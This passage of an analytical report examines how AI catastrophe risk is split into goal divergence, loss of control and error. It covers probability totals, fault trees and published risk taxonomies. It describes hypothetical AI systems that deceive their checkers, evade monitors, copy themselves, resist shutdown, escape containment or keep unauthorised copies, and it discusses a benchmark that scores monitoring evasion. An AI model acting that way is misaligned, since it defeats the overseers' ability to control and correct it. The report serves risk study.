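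The paper also separately lists human error, such as people failing to cover the right safety constraints. It notes that a loss can happen while every component works properly, if the system's state and surroundings combine badly. It might then be hard to find any error, unless failing to foresee the combination counts as one.

Loss of control is harder to place, because it is not one of the method's terms. In the theory behind STPA, whenever a system goes outside the safe limits that people are supposed to keep it within, it does so because control has been lost, so loss of control explains the hazard. But Barrett and colleagues also write of a "loss of control event", which happens when a trigger exposes weaknesses that have built up over time, such as complacency after years without an accident. In the grid case, the term could apply to the shutdown that failed, or to the whole period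 from the first hidden blackout.

Under the theory, nearly every catastrophic error in a system with safety controls is also a loss of control. The ministry with the wrong vaccine dose lost control in this sense because it failed to keep the dose within safe limits. But the theory concerns control of the whole operation, while people who fear AI usually mean control of the AI system. Chin and colleagues insist that a claim about control must specify who holds it and at what level. If it doesn't, the overlap between error and loss of control can be made to look almost complete or quite small.

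In the paper's worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag any plans for a bombing. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. The unsafe control actions are those of the people in charge, who might leave a poor agent in service, withdraw it too late or bring it back while it is still unsafe. They might do so because they miscalculated its error rate from a sample of messages, or because adding one keyword changed how it treated everything else. In another scenario, the agent acts on its own and deceives the people checking it, so they misunderstand what it is doing. That scenario combines a system that departs from its instructions, people who are mistaken and a failure of control.

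Barrett and colleagues sort their scenarios by the part of the loop where the problem occurs, but warn that most scenarios involve several parts. That overlap is harmless in a method for finding dangers. They also leave malicious people out of the analysis and say that the framework does not try to address alignment, even though misaligned goals appear in their table. They say it is an open question whether the framework would work for AI systems far more capable than people.

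### The repaired claim

The argument should therefore drop the claim that the labels name a cause, a state and an event. It can instead claim that they describe different parts of how a catastrophe happens. Goal divergence concerns the goals the system pursued, loss of control concerns what people could no longer do about the system's behavior, and catastrophic error concerns a mistake in the events leading to the harm. A single catastrophe can involve all three, whatever kinds of thing they are.

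This version also fills a gap in the original argument, which had only an invented story to show that the labels overlap. Points on a causal chain differ from the sides and angles of Stock's triangles because an earlier point can lead to a later one. People often fear goal divergence because they think it could lead to loss of control and then to catastrophe, so they already believe that some possible catastrophes carry both labels.

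The points have no fixed order. An error came first in the grid case, but one could also come last, as when a rescue team cuts the wrong cable. A system might also get a bad goal only after people have lost the ability to stop it, perhaps because it keeps learning. Barrett and colleagues add that a cause and a hazard can arise at the same time, and that a diagram of a control loop may show only the end of a longer path. "Different points of a chain" must therefore refer to a particular chain, and the points need not occur at different times.

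Redefining the terms may not remove the overlap. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition increases it, since every case of goal divergence becomes a case of loss of control. To remove it, a writer would have to make the categories exclusive by definition, as Shah and colleagues did with "misalignment" and "mistake", and even then the overlap disappears only for single acts.

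## What overlap does to a probability total

The size of the error from adding the probabilities of the three labels depends on how much the labels overlap. Nobody knows how much they overlap for real AI catastrophes, so an example with invented numbers is useful.

### A thousand futures

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures and 100 of them end in catastrophe. (Surveys have collected real estimates from AI experts, but these figures are made up, and 10% is only a convenient number.) The 100 catastrophes divide like this:

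| What the catastrophe involves | Futures |
|---|---|
| Goal divergence and loss of control | 40 |
| Error and loss of control | 15 |
| Goal divergence, error and loss of control | 10 |
| Misuse, then loss of control | 15 |
| Error alone | 12 |
| Goal divergence alone | 3 |
| Misuse, with people in control throughout | 5 |

The grid disaster belongs with the ten. The vaccine with the misplaced decimal point would be one of the twelve if the officials count as having kept control. The obedient system that designed a virus would be one of the five.

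A forecaster who could see all this would find goal divergence in 53 of the catastrophes, loss of control in 80 and error in 37, giving probabilities of 5.3%, 8.0% and 3.7%. Each figure is correct, but they add up to 17.0%, which is more than the 10.0% chance of catastrophe.

The standard way to remove the repeats is a method called inclusion–exclusion. The forecaster starts with 53 + 80 + 37 = 170 and subtracts the catastrophes that fall under each pair of labels. Goal divergence and loss of control occur together in 50, error and loss of control in 25, and goal divergence and error in 10, which makes 85. But the ten catastrophes with all three labels entered the sum three times and have now left it three times, so the forecaster has to add them back once:

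170 − 85 + 10 = 95.

In symbols, where *D*, *L* and *E* stand for catastrophes that involve goal divergence, loss of control and error:

If *D*, *L* and *E* stand for goal divergence, loss of control and catastrophic error, the probability of at least one of them is *P*(*D* or *L* or *E*) = *P*(*D*) + *P*(*L*) + *P*(*E*) − *P*(*D* and *L*) − *P*(*L* and *E*) − *P*(*D* and *E*) + *P*(*D* and *L* and *E*). Adding the three separate probabilities counts an outcome once for each category it belongs to. Subtracting the pairwise overlaps corrects this for outcomes in two categories but removes those in all three, so the last term adds them back.

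So 9.5% of the futures end in a catastrophe with at least one of the labels. Another 0.5% end in a catastrophe caused by misuse of a system that people control throughout, which the three-part list leaves out. The overlap therefore makes the sum of 17.0% too high by 75 futures, and the gap makes it too low by five. If the gap had contained 75 futures instead of five, the sum would have equalled the true total by accident.

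### What the three figures can settle

Someone who has only the three figures cannot do this subtraction. The probability of a catastrophe with at least one label is at least 8.0%, the largest of the three, and equals 8.0% if every catastrophe involving goal divergence or error also involves loss of control. It is at most 17.0%, the sum of the three, and reaches that only if the labels never overlap. The probability of a catastrophe of any kind is also at least 8.0%, but it has no useful upper limit because the figures don't cover catastrophes without a label.

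Asking the forecaster for the probability of each pair of labels would narrow the range a great deal. If the answers are 5.0%, 2.5% and 1.0%, only the probability of a catastrophe with all three labels is missing. It can't exceed 1.0%, which is the probability of one involving both goal divergence and error. It also can't be below 0.7%, since the probability of one involving goal divergence alone would then be negative. The total probability of catastrophe must therefore lie between 9.2% and 9.5%. People who want to combine such estimates would do better to ask about the pairs than to argue about the sum.

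A common shortcut is to assume that the labels are independent, meaning that one is no more or less likely when another is present. The probability that none of them applies is then 0.947 × 0.920 × 0.963, or 83.9%, which leaves 16.1% for at least one. This is hardly any closer to 9.5% than the result of adding the probabilities. Under independence, goal divergence and loss of control would occur together in about four futures out of 1,000, but in the example they occur together in 50. The labels tend to occur together because each, as the forecaster has used it, applies only to futures that end in catastrophe.

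The same calculation can work well on shares of cases, as opposed to shares of the whole population. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* uses it to combine the shares of diabetes cases due to different parts of people's diets, because adding the shares would overestimate their joint effect. Applied to the shares of the 100 catastrophes (53%, 80% and 37%), the formula gives 94.1%, very near the true 95%. But using it this way requires already knowing that there are 100 catastrophes, which is what the forecaster was trying to find out. The closeness is also partly luck. According to the diabetes study, the formula overestimates when bad habits tend to go together, although the study cites earlier work suggesting that its own estimates were reasonable.

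*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and reviews attempts to quantify AI risk. It finds that most current models assume their quantities are independent, and that this is "rarely justified" because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. The paper explains that people assume independence anyway because they would otherwise have to estimate how each pair of quantities is related. A model with five quantities has ten such pairs, and a model with ten has 45.

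### The state and the catastrophe

A total can also be wrong because a forecaster and the person compiling it have different events in mind. Suppose people lose control of an important AI system in 200 of the 1,000 futures, but in 120 of these they regain control in time or the system does little damage. A forecaster asked "How likely is loss of control?" may correctly answer 20%. The compiler, however, wanted the probability that people lose control *and a catastrophe follows*, which is 8.0%. If the compiler uses the 20% by mistake, the sum rises from 17.0% to 29.0%, and subtracting the overlaps between catastrophes will not correct the error.

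If there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI, and a 40% conditional probability of catastrophe if they do, the chance of both is 8%. Two forecasters who answer 20% and 8% might therefore agree about the risks but read the question differently, one as asking about any loss of control and the other as asking only about loss of control that ends in catastrophe.

The problem is probably worse for goal divergence. Bengio and colleagues' agent that ignored the coin after it was moved already had a goal nobody intended, so the probability that *some* system will have such a goal is 100%.

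### One place for each catastrophe

To get a sum that is also a total, a forecaster can sort the futures by initiating cause, the first departure from safe operation, and then by whether people lose control. In the ten futures that involve both goal divergence and error, let the error come first, as the scoring slip did in the grid case. That puts 25 + 12 catastrophes under error, 40 + 3 under goal divergence and 15 + 5 under misuse. The table also shows how many futures of each sort there are, using further invented numbers that fit the 200 in which people lose control:

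| Initiating cause | Catastrophes where people lose control | Catastrophes where people keep control | All catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 25 in 50 futures | 12 in 150 futures | 37 |
| Goal divergence | 40 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 43 |
| Misuse | 15 in 50 | 5 in 50 | 20 |
| None of these | – | 0 in 500 | 0 |
| Total | 80 in 200 | 20 in 800 | 100 |

Each future now has one place. Loss of control has become a column, so nobody will be tempted to add it to the causes.

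The table also suggests a general formula. Let *i* be an initiating cause, *L* mean that people lose control, *K* that they keep it, and *C* that there is a catastrophe. The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means adding up the results for every cause:

*P*(*C*) = Σ *P*(*i*) × [*P*(*L* | *i*) × *P*(*C* | *L*, *i*) + *P*(*K* | *i*) × *P*(*C* | *K*, *i*)].

For goal divergence, this is 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 0.043, or 4.3%. Error contributes 3.7% and misuse 2.0%, so the total is 10.0%. People who think of AI catastrophe mainly as loss of control can easily forget the second term in the brackets, which covers catastrophes without loss of control. Leaving that term out for all three causes would omit a fifth of the catastrophes in this example, including the vaccine and the virus.

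Engineers have long worked in a similar way, using event trees. An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and branches each time a safety system or an operator might succeed or fail. The probability at each branch depends on the path that led there. Jackson and colleagues, who describe the method, trace its first large-scale use to a nuclear reactor study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. One of the AI methods they review, by Murray and colleagues, multiplies how often an initiating event happens by the chance that the rest of the chain follows and by the size of the harm.

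A long future may contain hundreds of errors and misuses that come to nothing, so it may not be obvious which one initiated a catastrophe. The table doesn't show this difficulty. Counting how often events happen also helps here, because forecasters can follow each occurrence separately without choosing one as the initiating cause. They will count a future twice if two unrelated chains both end in catastrophe, but this hardly matters when catastrophes are rare. Two unrelated routes with a 1% chance each would both end in catastrophe in one future out of 10,000.

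The rule that error comes first is a convention. If goal divergence came first, 27 catastrophes would be counted under error and 53 under goal divergence, but the total would still be 100. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, propose a similar method for public health, dividing the cases of a disease according to the order in which the risk factors take effect. An order based on how things happen is better than an arbitrary one, but in an AI catastrophe the order may vary from one case to the next. A careful forecaster would look at each route separately, especially where misuse and error are mixed, as when an extortionist wrongly believes that he can recall his agent.

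A real table would also need a probability for "none of these". The war in which two AGIs do exactly what their generals want and together kill everybody might belong there. Jackson and colleagues report a concern raised at the workshop that totals built from a set of scenarios may be lower limits, because nobody can list every scenario. Giving each scenario one place in the table prevents double counting, but it doesn't account for scenarios nobody thought of.

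### When more than 100% is correct

Counting each catastrophe once gives the right total, but someone deciding how to spend a safety budget may want to know how many catastrophes dealing with one factor would prevent. Suppose that each factor was necessary wherever it was present, so that removing either the scoring slip or the wrong goal would have prevented the grid disaster. Preventing goal divergence would then avert 53% of the catastrophes, keeping control would avert 80%, and eliminating error would avert 37%. These figures are all correct even though they add up to 170%, because a catastrophe with more than one factor is included in the figure for each.

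This is the best defence of overlapping numbers, and epidemiologists have used such numbers for decades. They use the term "attributable fraction" for the share of cases that would not have happened without a given factor. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives an invented example about head and neck cancers. The yearly rates per 100,000 people are 1 for those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. If the differences are all causal, then among people who do both, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75%) and drinking for 8 (67%).

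The shares add up to more than 100% because some cases need both habits. Drinking alone adds two cases to the background rate and smoking alone adds three, so the remaining six of the 12 must come from the combination (assuming there is nobody for whom either habit would have been enough). Inclusion–exclusion applies to people here as it did to futures earlier, so giving up both habits would prevent 9 + 8 − 6 = 11 cases.

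Rothman and Greenland also describe the mistake of assuming that such shares can't add up to more than 100%. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that work exposures might account for as much as 40% of cancer. Critics objected that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much that far less than 40% was left. The 40% figure may have been too high, but the objection was invalid because one cancer can be due to both smoking and a job. Someone could make the same mistake about AI by arguing that if 80% of catastrophes involve loss of control, no more than 20% can involve error, when in the example 37% involve error.

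Sometimes responsibility can't sensibly be divided between causes. Rothman and Greenland mention a trait called yellow shanks, which appears in some strains of fowl only if the birds eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic. Another, who has only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, will blame the feed. Both are right about their own flocks, but it makes no sense to ask what percentage of a bird's yellow shanks comes from its genes. It also makes no sense to ask how much of the grid disaster was due to the scoring slip and how much to the wrong goal.

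The overlap helps when choosing remedies. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, gives the example of heart disease caused by smoking, inactivity and poor diet together. It counts such cases under each factor and points out that having several causes gives people a choice of how to prevent the disease. If the shares must add up to 100%, *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes assigning them to *combinations* of causes. The list of 100 catastrophes at the start of the example does roughly this, with one row for goal divergence plus loss of control and another for goal divergence alone.

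The defence assumes that each factor was necessary, which may not be true. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes two people exposed to the same two harmful substances. The first would become ill from either substance alone, and the second only from both together. Removing either substance saves only the second person, so each seems to account for half of the illness. The figures would be the same if each substance had made a different person ill. Group data cannot distinguish between these explanations, although the illness comes about very differently in each.

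Something similar could happen in the ten futures where all three labels apply. Perhaps a technician revokes the wrong credentials for a system that would have escaped anyway, and his mistake would have been fatal even if the system had been well behaved. If all ten are like that, preventing goal divergence alone averts 43 catastrophes and eliminating error alone averts 27. Doing both averts 80, which is more than the sum of 70. If both factors are instead necessary in those ten futures, the separate figures are 53 and 37, and doing both still averts 80, which is less than the sum of 90. So the number of catastrophes that involve a factor doesn't by itself show how many catastrophes removing it would prevent.

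### Shared causes in a fault tree

A fault tree works in the opposite direction from an event tree. It begins with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The branches meet at gates. An AND gate requires everything below it to happen, and an OR gate requires at least one thing to happen.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents such a tree for one kind of AI catastrophe. In its scenario, people build an AI system that can repeatedly improve itself. The system becomes a superintelligence, far more intelligent than humans in every respect, and gains enough of an advantage to take over the world. The top of the tree is an AND gate, because a catastrophe requires the superintelligence both to gain this advantage and to use it unsafely.

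All six conditions below the gate are necessary. Such a superintelligence can gain the advantage only if it is possible, people build the system it develops from, and their attempts to contain it fail. It will act unsafely only if it has not acquired safe goals from its designers or developed them on its own, and nothing deters it from causing harm. On this model, losing control and goal divergence are two requirements for the same catastrophe. Adding their probabilities would overstate the risk of that catastrophe, because it requires both.

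Error and misuse are further down the tree, among the reasons why people might fail to make the goals safe. People might not try, or their attempt might fail because the designers choose a goal that turns out to be dangerous, the designers make a coding mistake, or a rogue team member interferes. An OR gate connects these causes of failure, so any one of them is enough to make the attempt fail. The labels therefore sit at different levels of the tree, and a reader would not put them in one list.

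Barrett and Baum assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, and they acknowledge that people may disagree. This report counts permanently losing the ability to direct humanity's future as a catastrophe, so a superintelligence that kept its advantage for good would be catastrophic even if it treated everybody kindly. In such cases, the right-hand side of the tree would be unnecessary. The tree also leaves out the vaccine and the virus, since it covers only catastrophes in which an AI system seizes control.

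Trees handle a cause that affects more than one branch better than lists do, provided that whoever does the calculation notices the shared cause. Suppose a simplified grid disaster requires both a wrong goal and a failed shutdown. A scoring slip that leads to both has a 10% chance of occurring. Some other training fault, which produces only a wrong goal, has a 5% chance, and so does a credentials mistake that disables only the shutdown. If these three faults are independent, the chance of a wrong goal is 14.5%, and so is the chance of a failed shutdown. Multiplying those two figures gives 2.1%. But the slip is enough to cause the disaster by itself, so the correct figure is 10% plus the small chance that both other faults occur without it, or about 10.2%.

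Ignoring the shared cause makes this estimate five times too low, whereas adding the labels made the earlier total too high. The correct method is to find the smallest sets of faults that would be enough to cause the disaster, which engineers call minimal cut sets. There are two here: the slip alone, and the other two faults together. The slip forms only one cut set, even though it appears in both branches of the tree.

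Barrett and Baum's tree has shared causes of this sort. They suggest that review boards could stop dangerous projects and require containment, so a weak board would make failures more likely in two of the six conditions. How fast the system improves itself matters on both sides of the top gate. If the system improves very fast, people have no time to limit it and no chance to train its goals along the way. Multiplying separate estimates for the six conditions would miss these connections.

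Barrett and Baum don't assign any probabilities, because they consider many of them too uncertain. At two points, they are not even sure whether the gate should be AND or OR. One of these points concerns the safety measures that designers build in beforehand and those they take while the system is improving itself. Either kind might be enough, or both might be needed. If each has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance of overall failure is 4% when either is enough and 36% when both are needed. Barrett and Baum suggest giving a probability to each possibility. If the two seemed equally likely, the estimate would be 20%, though that would hide a fairly basic disagreement about what makes AI safe.

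People who estimate the probabilities of a tree's branches may overlook whatever the diagram leaves out, as psychologists have found in experiments with fault trees. A tree of failures is also a poor fit for the losses that Barrett and colleagues discuss in their work on control loops, where every component works properly but the combination is dangerous.

### A score that requires a bad motive

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, also think loss of control requires several things at once, and they do attach numbers to them. Borrowing from theories of crime, they look for a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to continue despite monitoring. They divide these factors into 13 aspects, such as power-seeking and skill at cyberattacks, and measure them with 29 sets of tests. Each result is a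 number from 0 to 1. They average the results within each factor and multiply the three averages:

score = motive × capability × monitoring evasion.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 language models, which scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Each score comes from multiplying average results on quite different tests, so 0.17 doesn't mean a 17% chance of losing control. One test of motive counts how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, which they treat as a sign of curiosity.

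Multiplying averages can also hide whether the factors occur together. Suppose a model's motive and evasion scores are each 0.8 in half of all situations and 0 in the rest. Each score averages 0.4, and the product of the averages is 0.16. But the average of the products is 0.32 if the high scores occur in the same situations, and 0 if they never coincide. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't capture in detail how the factors interact.

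The paper checks the score against 400 simulated cases in which an AI agent might pursue a harmful objective. Models with higher scores failed more often on average, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). For individual scenarios rather than model averages, the correlation was 0.57. This is decent evidence that the score can help predict such failures. But every scenario combined one aspect from each of the three factors, and a failure counted only if the agent both achieved the harmful objective and escaped the monitor's notice. The check therefore can't show whether people might lose control when one factor is missing.

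Huang and colleagues' score is a product, so it is zero for any system without a misaligned motive, however capable the system is. By the report's invented numbers, 80 of 100 catastrophes involve loss of control. Of these, the score leaves out the 15 that begin with error and involve no goal divergence, like the revoked credentials, and the 15 that follow misuse. It also leaves out the 20 catastrophes in which people keep control, so it covers 50 of the 100. Huang and colleagues deliberately set aside ordinary technical failures and human misuse, which is reasonable for finding out which models are prone to one dangerous pattern of behaviour. Anyone who used the score to measure loss of control in general would need to add the routes through error and misuse.

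Huang and colleagues' tests do not separate the routes perfectly, though. In one scenario, the agent is supposed to analyse malware and then delete it, but its standing instructions also tell it to keep an unauthorised copy, which it does. They count this as a failure involving a misaligned motive, but the agent was following its instructions, so it looks more like the extortionist's agent than the grid system.

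## Where published risk lists and rules place the three labels

Huang and colleagues could set aside error and misuse because they wanted to measure one dangerous pattern of behaviour. Risk lists written for regulators, companies or other researchers are usually meant to leave out as little as possible, so they have to include goal divergence, loss of control and error, but they place them in quite different categories.

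### Lists of causes and lists of harms

The AI Risk Repository is a database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere have compiled from other people's lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) described a first version with 777 risks from 43 documents. By March 2026 the database had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents, according to Slattery (2026) on the publication page for *The AI risk repository*, an updated version of the paper.

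Slattery and colleagues wanted to combine all these lists into one classification, but the lists were of two kinds. Some sorted risks by how, when or why they arise, under headings such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others sorted them into particular hazards and harms, such as "Misuse" or "Noisy Training Data". An entry from one kind of list often had no sensible place in the other, so Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies, one for causes and one for what they call domains, and used both to classify the risks in the database.

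This finding differs slightly from the complaint about the three-part list. Slattery and colleagues found that the field's lists, taken together, mixed causes with hazards and harms, which doesn't imply that any single list did. But their examples do suggest that the line between causes and hazards or harms is hard to draw. Noisy training data and misuse are surely both causes of harm, yet both headings come from the side meant for hazards and harms.

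### Three questions about each risk

The causal taxonomy consists of three questions, which Slattery and colleagues adapted from a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy. In the 2026 version, the answers divide like this:

| Question | Answers and their share of the risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | A human's 38%, an AI system's 42%, other 20% |
| Intent: is it an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Expected 35%, unexpected 35%, other 30% |
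| Timing: when does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

Frické's jeweller sorted his rings the same way, giving each one a single place under each question. The answers are mutually exclusive because a risk that fits two of them, such as one that could arise both before and after deployment, goes under "other". That category also includes risks whose original descriptions were vague, so the 20% in the first row doesn't show how many risks involve both a human and an AI system.

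The taxonomy's definition of intentional risk also supports one side of the argument between Krueger and his commenters. It defines an intentional risk as one that occurs as an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal, so a side effect that somebody foresaw and accepted counts as intentional. Bob's purchase of the AI strategist would count, although he was not trying to give it control of the universe.

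Coders classify a risk as its original author presented it, so the same grid disaster could be classified in two ways. An author who blamed the system would describe an AI that deliberately blacked out districts after deployment, while one who blamed the engineers would describe an unintended human mistake made before deployment. Both descriptions are accurate, but the database would list them as separate entries with different answers to all three questions.

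The 1,725 entries come from 74 documents on one subject, so many must describe the same dangers in different words. The percentages therefore measure how much has been written about each kind of risk. Although 42% of entries attribute the risk to a decision or action by an AI system, this is no evidence that AI systems would cause 42% of the harm. Slattery and colleagues say that the database doesn't capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact.

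### The labels in the domain taxonomy

The second taxonomy divides seven domains into 24 subdomains. Goal divergence has a subdomain of its own, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The nearest match for error is "Lack of capability or robustness", which covers bugs and oversights in design as well as systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Both subdomains are in the seventh domain, which covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

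No subdomain is called "loss of control", but the idea turns up in the descriptions of at least four:

- Systems with the wrong goals may resist attempts to shut them down.
- Dangerous capabilities, such as deception, may be enough by themselves for people to lose control of a system.
- Organisations may hand control to AI systems to save money or keep up with competitors, which comes under loss of human agency and autonomy.
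- Autonomous weapons may escape their operators' control, which comes up under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

Counting the entries about loss of control would mean searching all four, and probably others. We would expect the entries to be scattered like this if misuse, goal divergence and error can each lead to loss of control. The scattering makes the subject harder to look up, but it avoids presenting loss of control as an alternative to its own causes.

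Slattery and colleagues say the domains are not mutually exclusive and give the example of AI-written disinformation, which belongs under both misinformation and malicious actors. But when they coded the database, they put each entry only in the most relevant category. The grid disaster would fit the subdomains for wrong goals and design errors, and also the one for dangerous capabilities because the system copied itself. A coder would probably put it under wrong goals.

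The 2024 version put 8% of entries under wrong goals and 9% under lack of capability or robustness. Each entry has only one place, so together these make up 17% of the entries. But giving each entry one place also hides overlap, so the two figures don't show how often an author who feared wrong goals thought a design error would cause them. Placement also depends partly on judgement. A single reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team where necessary, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks in the same way.

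### Separating causes from effects

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, object that the repository's two taxonomies are "not cleanly separated by cause and effect". They give the seventh domain as an example. Discrimination, in the first domain, is a harm to people, whereas a badly designed AI system, in the seventh, is a possible cause of harm. They were writing about the 2024 version, but the 2026 version keeps the seventh domain and adds another possible cause to it, the interaction of several AI systems.

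How Slattery and colleagues built the taxonomy helps explain this. They started with a 2022 classification by Laura Weidinger and others, whose six areas included discrimination, misinformation harms, and environmental and socioeconomic harms, and tried to fit the risks they had collected into it. The risks that most often did not fit involved AI system failures, security vulnerabilities, and competition or weak governance. The seventh domain therefore includes risks that had no place in a list made up largely of harms, so it is not surprising that many of them are causes. The starting list was already somewhat mixed, since one of its six areas was malicious uses.

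Gipiškis and colleagues propose keeping harms and risk sources entirely apart. They define a harm as a negative event or development that brings damage or loss to people, property or the environment. A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. Harms get a taxonomy of their own, and five dimensions describe the sources:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, partially intentional |
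| Entity | Human, AI, a combination |
| Failure dynamics | An isolated failure, a failure of the whole system |
| Technical attributes | Something the AI can do, something it does inadequately |
| Stage | Before deployment, after deployment |

The first two dimensions improve on the repository's because they include a named category for mixed cases, which the repository classes as "other". The third has no counterpart in the repository's causal taxonomy. It covers disasters like the stock-market "Flash Crash" of 2010, which arose partly from interactions among several trading programs that were each doing what their owners intended.

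Under this scheme, the harm in the grid disaster is a failure of critical infrastructure, and humans and AI together caused it. The disaster is hard to place on the fourth dimension, because the system's skill at copying itself was a capability and its bad training was an inadequacy. Gipiškis and colleagues intend the values within each dimension to be mutually exclusive, but they concede that the boundary between capability and inadequacy can blur, since an AI that writes falsehoods might be good at writing fiction or bad at telling the truth.

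Examples of goal divergence and error both come under inadequacy, which includes rewards that encourage unwanted behaviour and a self-driving car that crashes because it failed to recognise an object. Loss of control has no heading among the harms or the dimensions. This is a gap if humanity's permanent loss of control over its future would be a harm in itself, as most people who fear it believe.

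The proposal moves most of the causes out of the list of harms, but some remain. It first divides harms by how they come about, into direct harms, which come from what AI systems produce or do, and "negative externalities", which come from making and running the hardware or arise in other indirect ways. The direct harms also include autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, which people usually fear for the damage they would cause. Gipiškis and colleagues may accept this, since they think there is no obviously best way to organise a long list of risk sources and that completeness matters more.

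### A regulator's arrangement and a scientific one

Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue so that people drafting standards and codes of practice could copy text directly from it. Like the catalogue, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI separates sources of risk from the risks themselves. Appendix 1.3 lists the sources, including misalignment and poor reliability, and Appendix 1.4 lists the risks: weapons capable of mass casualties, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

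The Code therefore treats goal divergence, and roughly speaking error, as a possible cause of loss of control, so it would be a mistake to add the probability of misalignment to that of loss of control. The Code's arrangement comes closer than the other lists to the causal order that people usually have in mind when they worry about wrong goals.

The four risks in Appendix 1.4 can still overlap. An AI system might break into a data centre to escape its operators, then manipulate people into leaving it alone. That would involve cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control, and it would involve all four risks if the system later helped build a weapon. A company that assesses each risk separately would consider this scenario several times. The repetition adds some work, but the company might have missed the scenario altogether if the list had fewer entries and no overlap.

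The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside error, which appears as "reliability challenges". In the Code, by contrast, poor reliability is one of the things that can lead to loss of control. Misalignment has no heading in the report's table of contents.

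A fault that disables a system's off switch belongs under both headings, so a reader can find it under either one, which is useful in a reference work. The contents also list "risks to human autonomy" under systemic risks, so the case of a society that slowly stopped making its own decisions could plausibly belong there, under loss of control, or in both places.

### Grouping dangers by what to do about them

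Shah and colleagues deliberately avoid using loss of control as a heading. They divide risks into four areas, misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to the remedies each requires. They say they group pathways to harm by abstract features, such as which actor has bad intent, rather than by concrete domains, such as cyber offence and loss of human control, which are two of the four risks in the Code's Appendix 1.4.

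A developer can guard a model's weights, vet users and watch for suspicious requests to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. These measures help little if the system itself is the adversary. For that case, Shah and colleagues propose two defences. The first is to train the system so that it doesn't acquire the wrong goals. The second is to limit its access and monitor it closely, as a company would with an employee it doesn't trust, so that it can't do severe harm even if the training has failed.

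The two lines of defence correspond fairly well to two of the three labels. The first guards against goal divergence, and the second is meant to keep people in control if goal divergence happens anyway. Shah and colleagues count "unintended, active loss of control" as part of misalignment, so both labels fall under misalignment and describe successive points at which the defence can fail. If people gave away control gradually, with no system seizing it, that would presumably count as a structural risk. Shah and colleagues use that term for harms that arise from several people, organisations or systems together and that no single person or system could have prevented by behaving differently.

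Their example of a mistake also concerns a power grid. An AI agent doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work well against them. They do mention four specific measures:

- making the system more capable
- keeping it out of situations where the stakes are extreme
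- checking that its actions are safe before it carries them out
- deploying it in stages

They also believe that severe harm from AI mistakes is significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They say these areas overlap, but the comparison is still valid because one category can be more likely than another even when the two share members.

But the judgement depends heavily on the narrow definition of "mistake", which excludes human errors such as the engineers' scoring error. If systems commonly acquire the wrong goals through such errors, human error could cause a large share of the catastrophes that Shah and colleagues would classify as misalignment. Their remark therefore doesn't imply that every kind of catastrophic error is unlikely.

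### An earlier list by source

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), an influential paper by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, groups the risks under four headings. "Malicious use" covers people who intend harm, "AI race" competition that pushes companies and countries into unsafe choices, and "organisational risks" accidents in the organisations that build and run AI. "Rogue AIs" covers systems that people fail to control, for instance because their goals have drifted or they seek power.

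This list keeps to one basis better than the three-part list does, because each heading names a source of danger. But like any list of causes, it can't place every catastrophe under a single heading, because a catastrophe can have several causes. A company racing its rivals might skip a safety test, miss a scoring error and release a system that nobody can stop, and three of the four headings would then apply. Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss how their sources interact, so they would expect this overlap.

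"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" gives much more space than Shah and colleagues do to the conditions in which AI is developed. Two of its headings cover competition and organisational habits, which Shah and colleagues mostly place under structural risks, a category they do not address. Both lists make sense given their intended users, since an AI developer can do a lot about its own safety culture but little about an arms race between states.

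The six arrangements put the labels in these places:

| | Goal divergence | Loss of control | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, domains | A subdomain of its own | Scattered over several subdomains | A neighbouring subdomain |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | A kind of technical inadequacy | No heading | A kind of technical inadequacy |
| The EU Code | A source of risk | A risk | A source of risk, as poor reliability |
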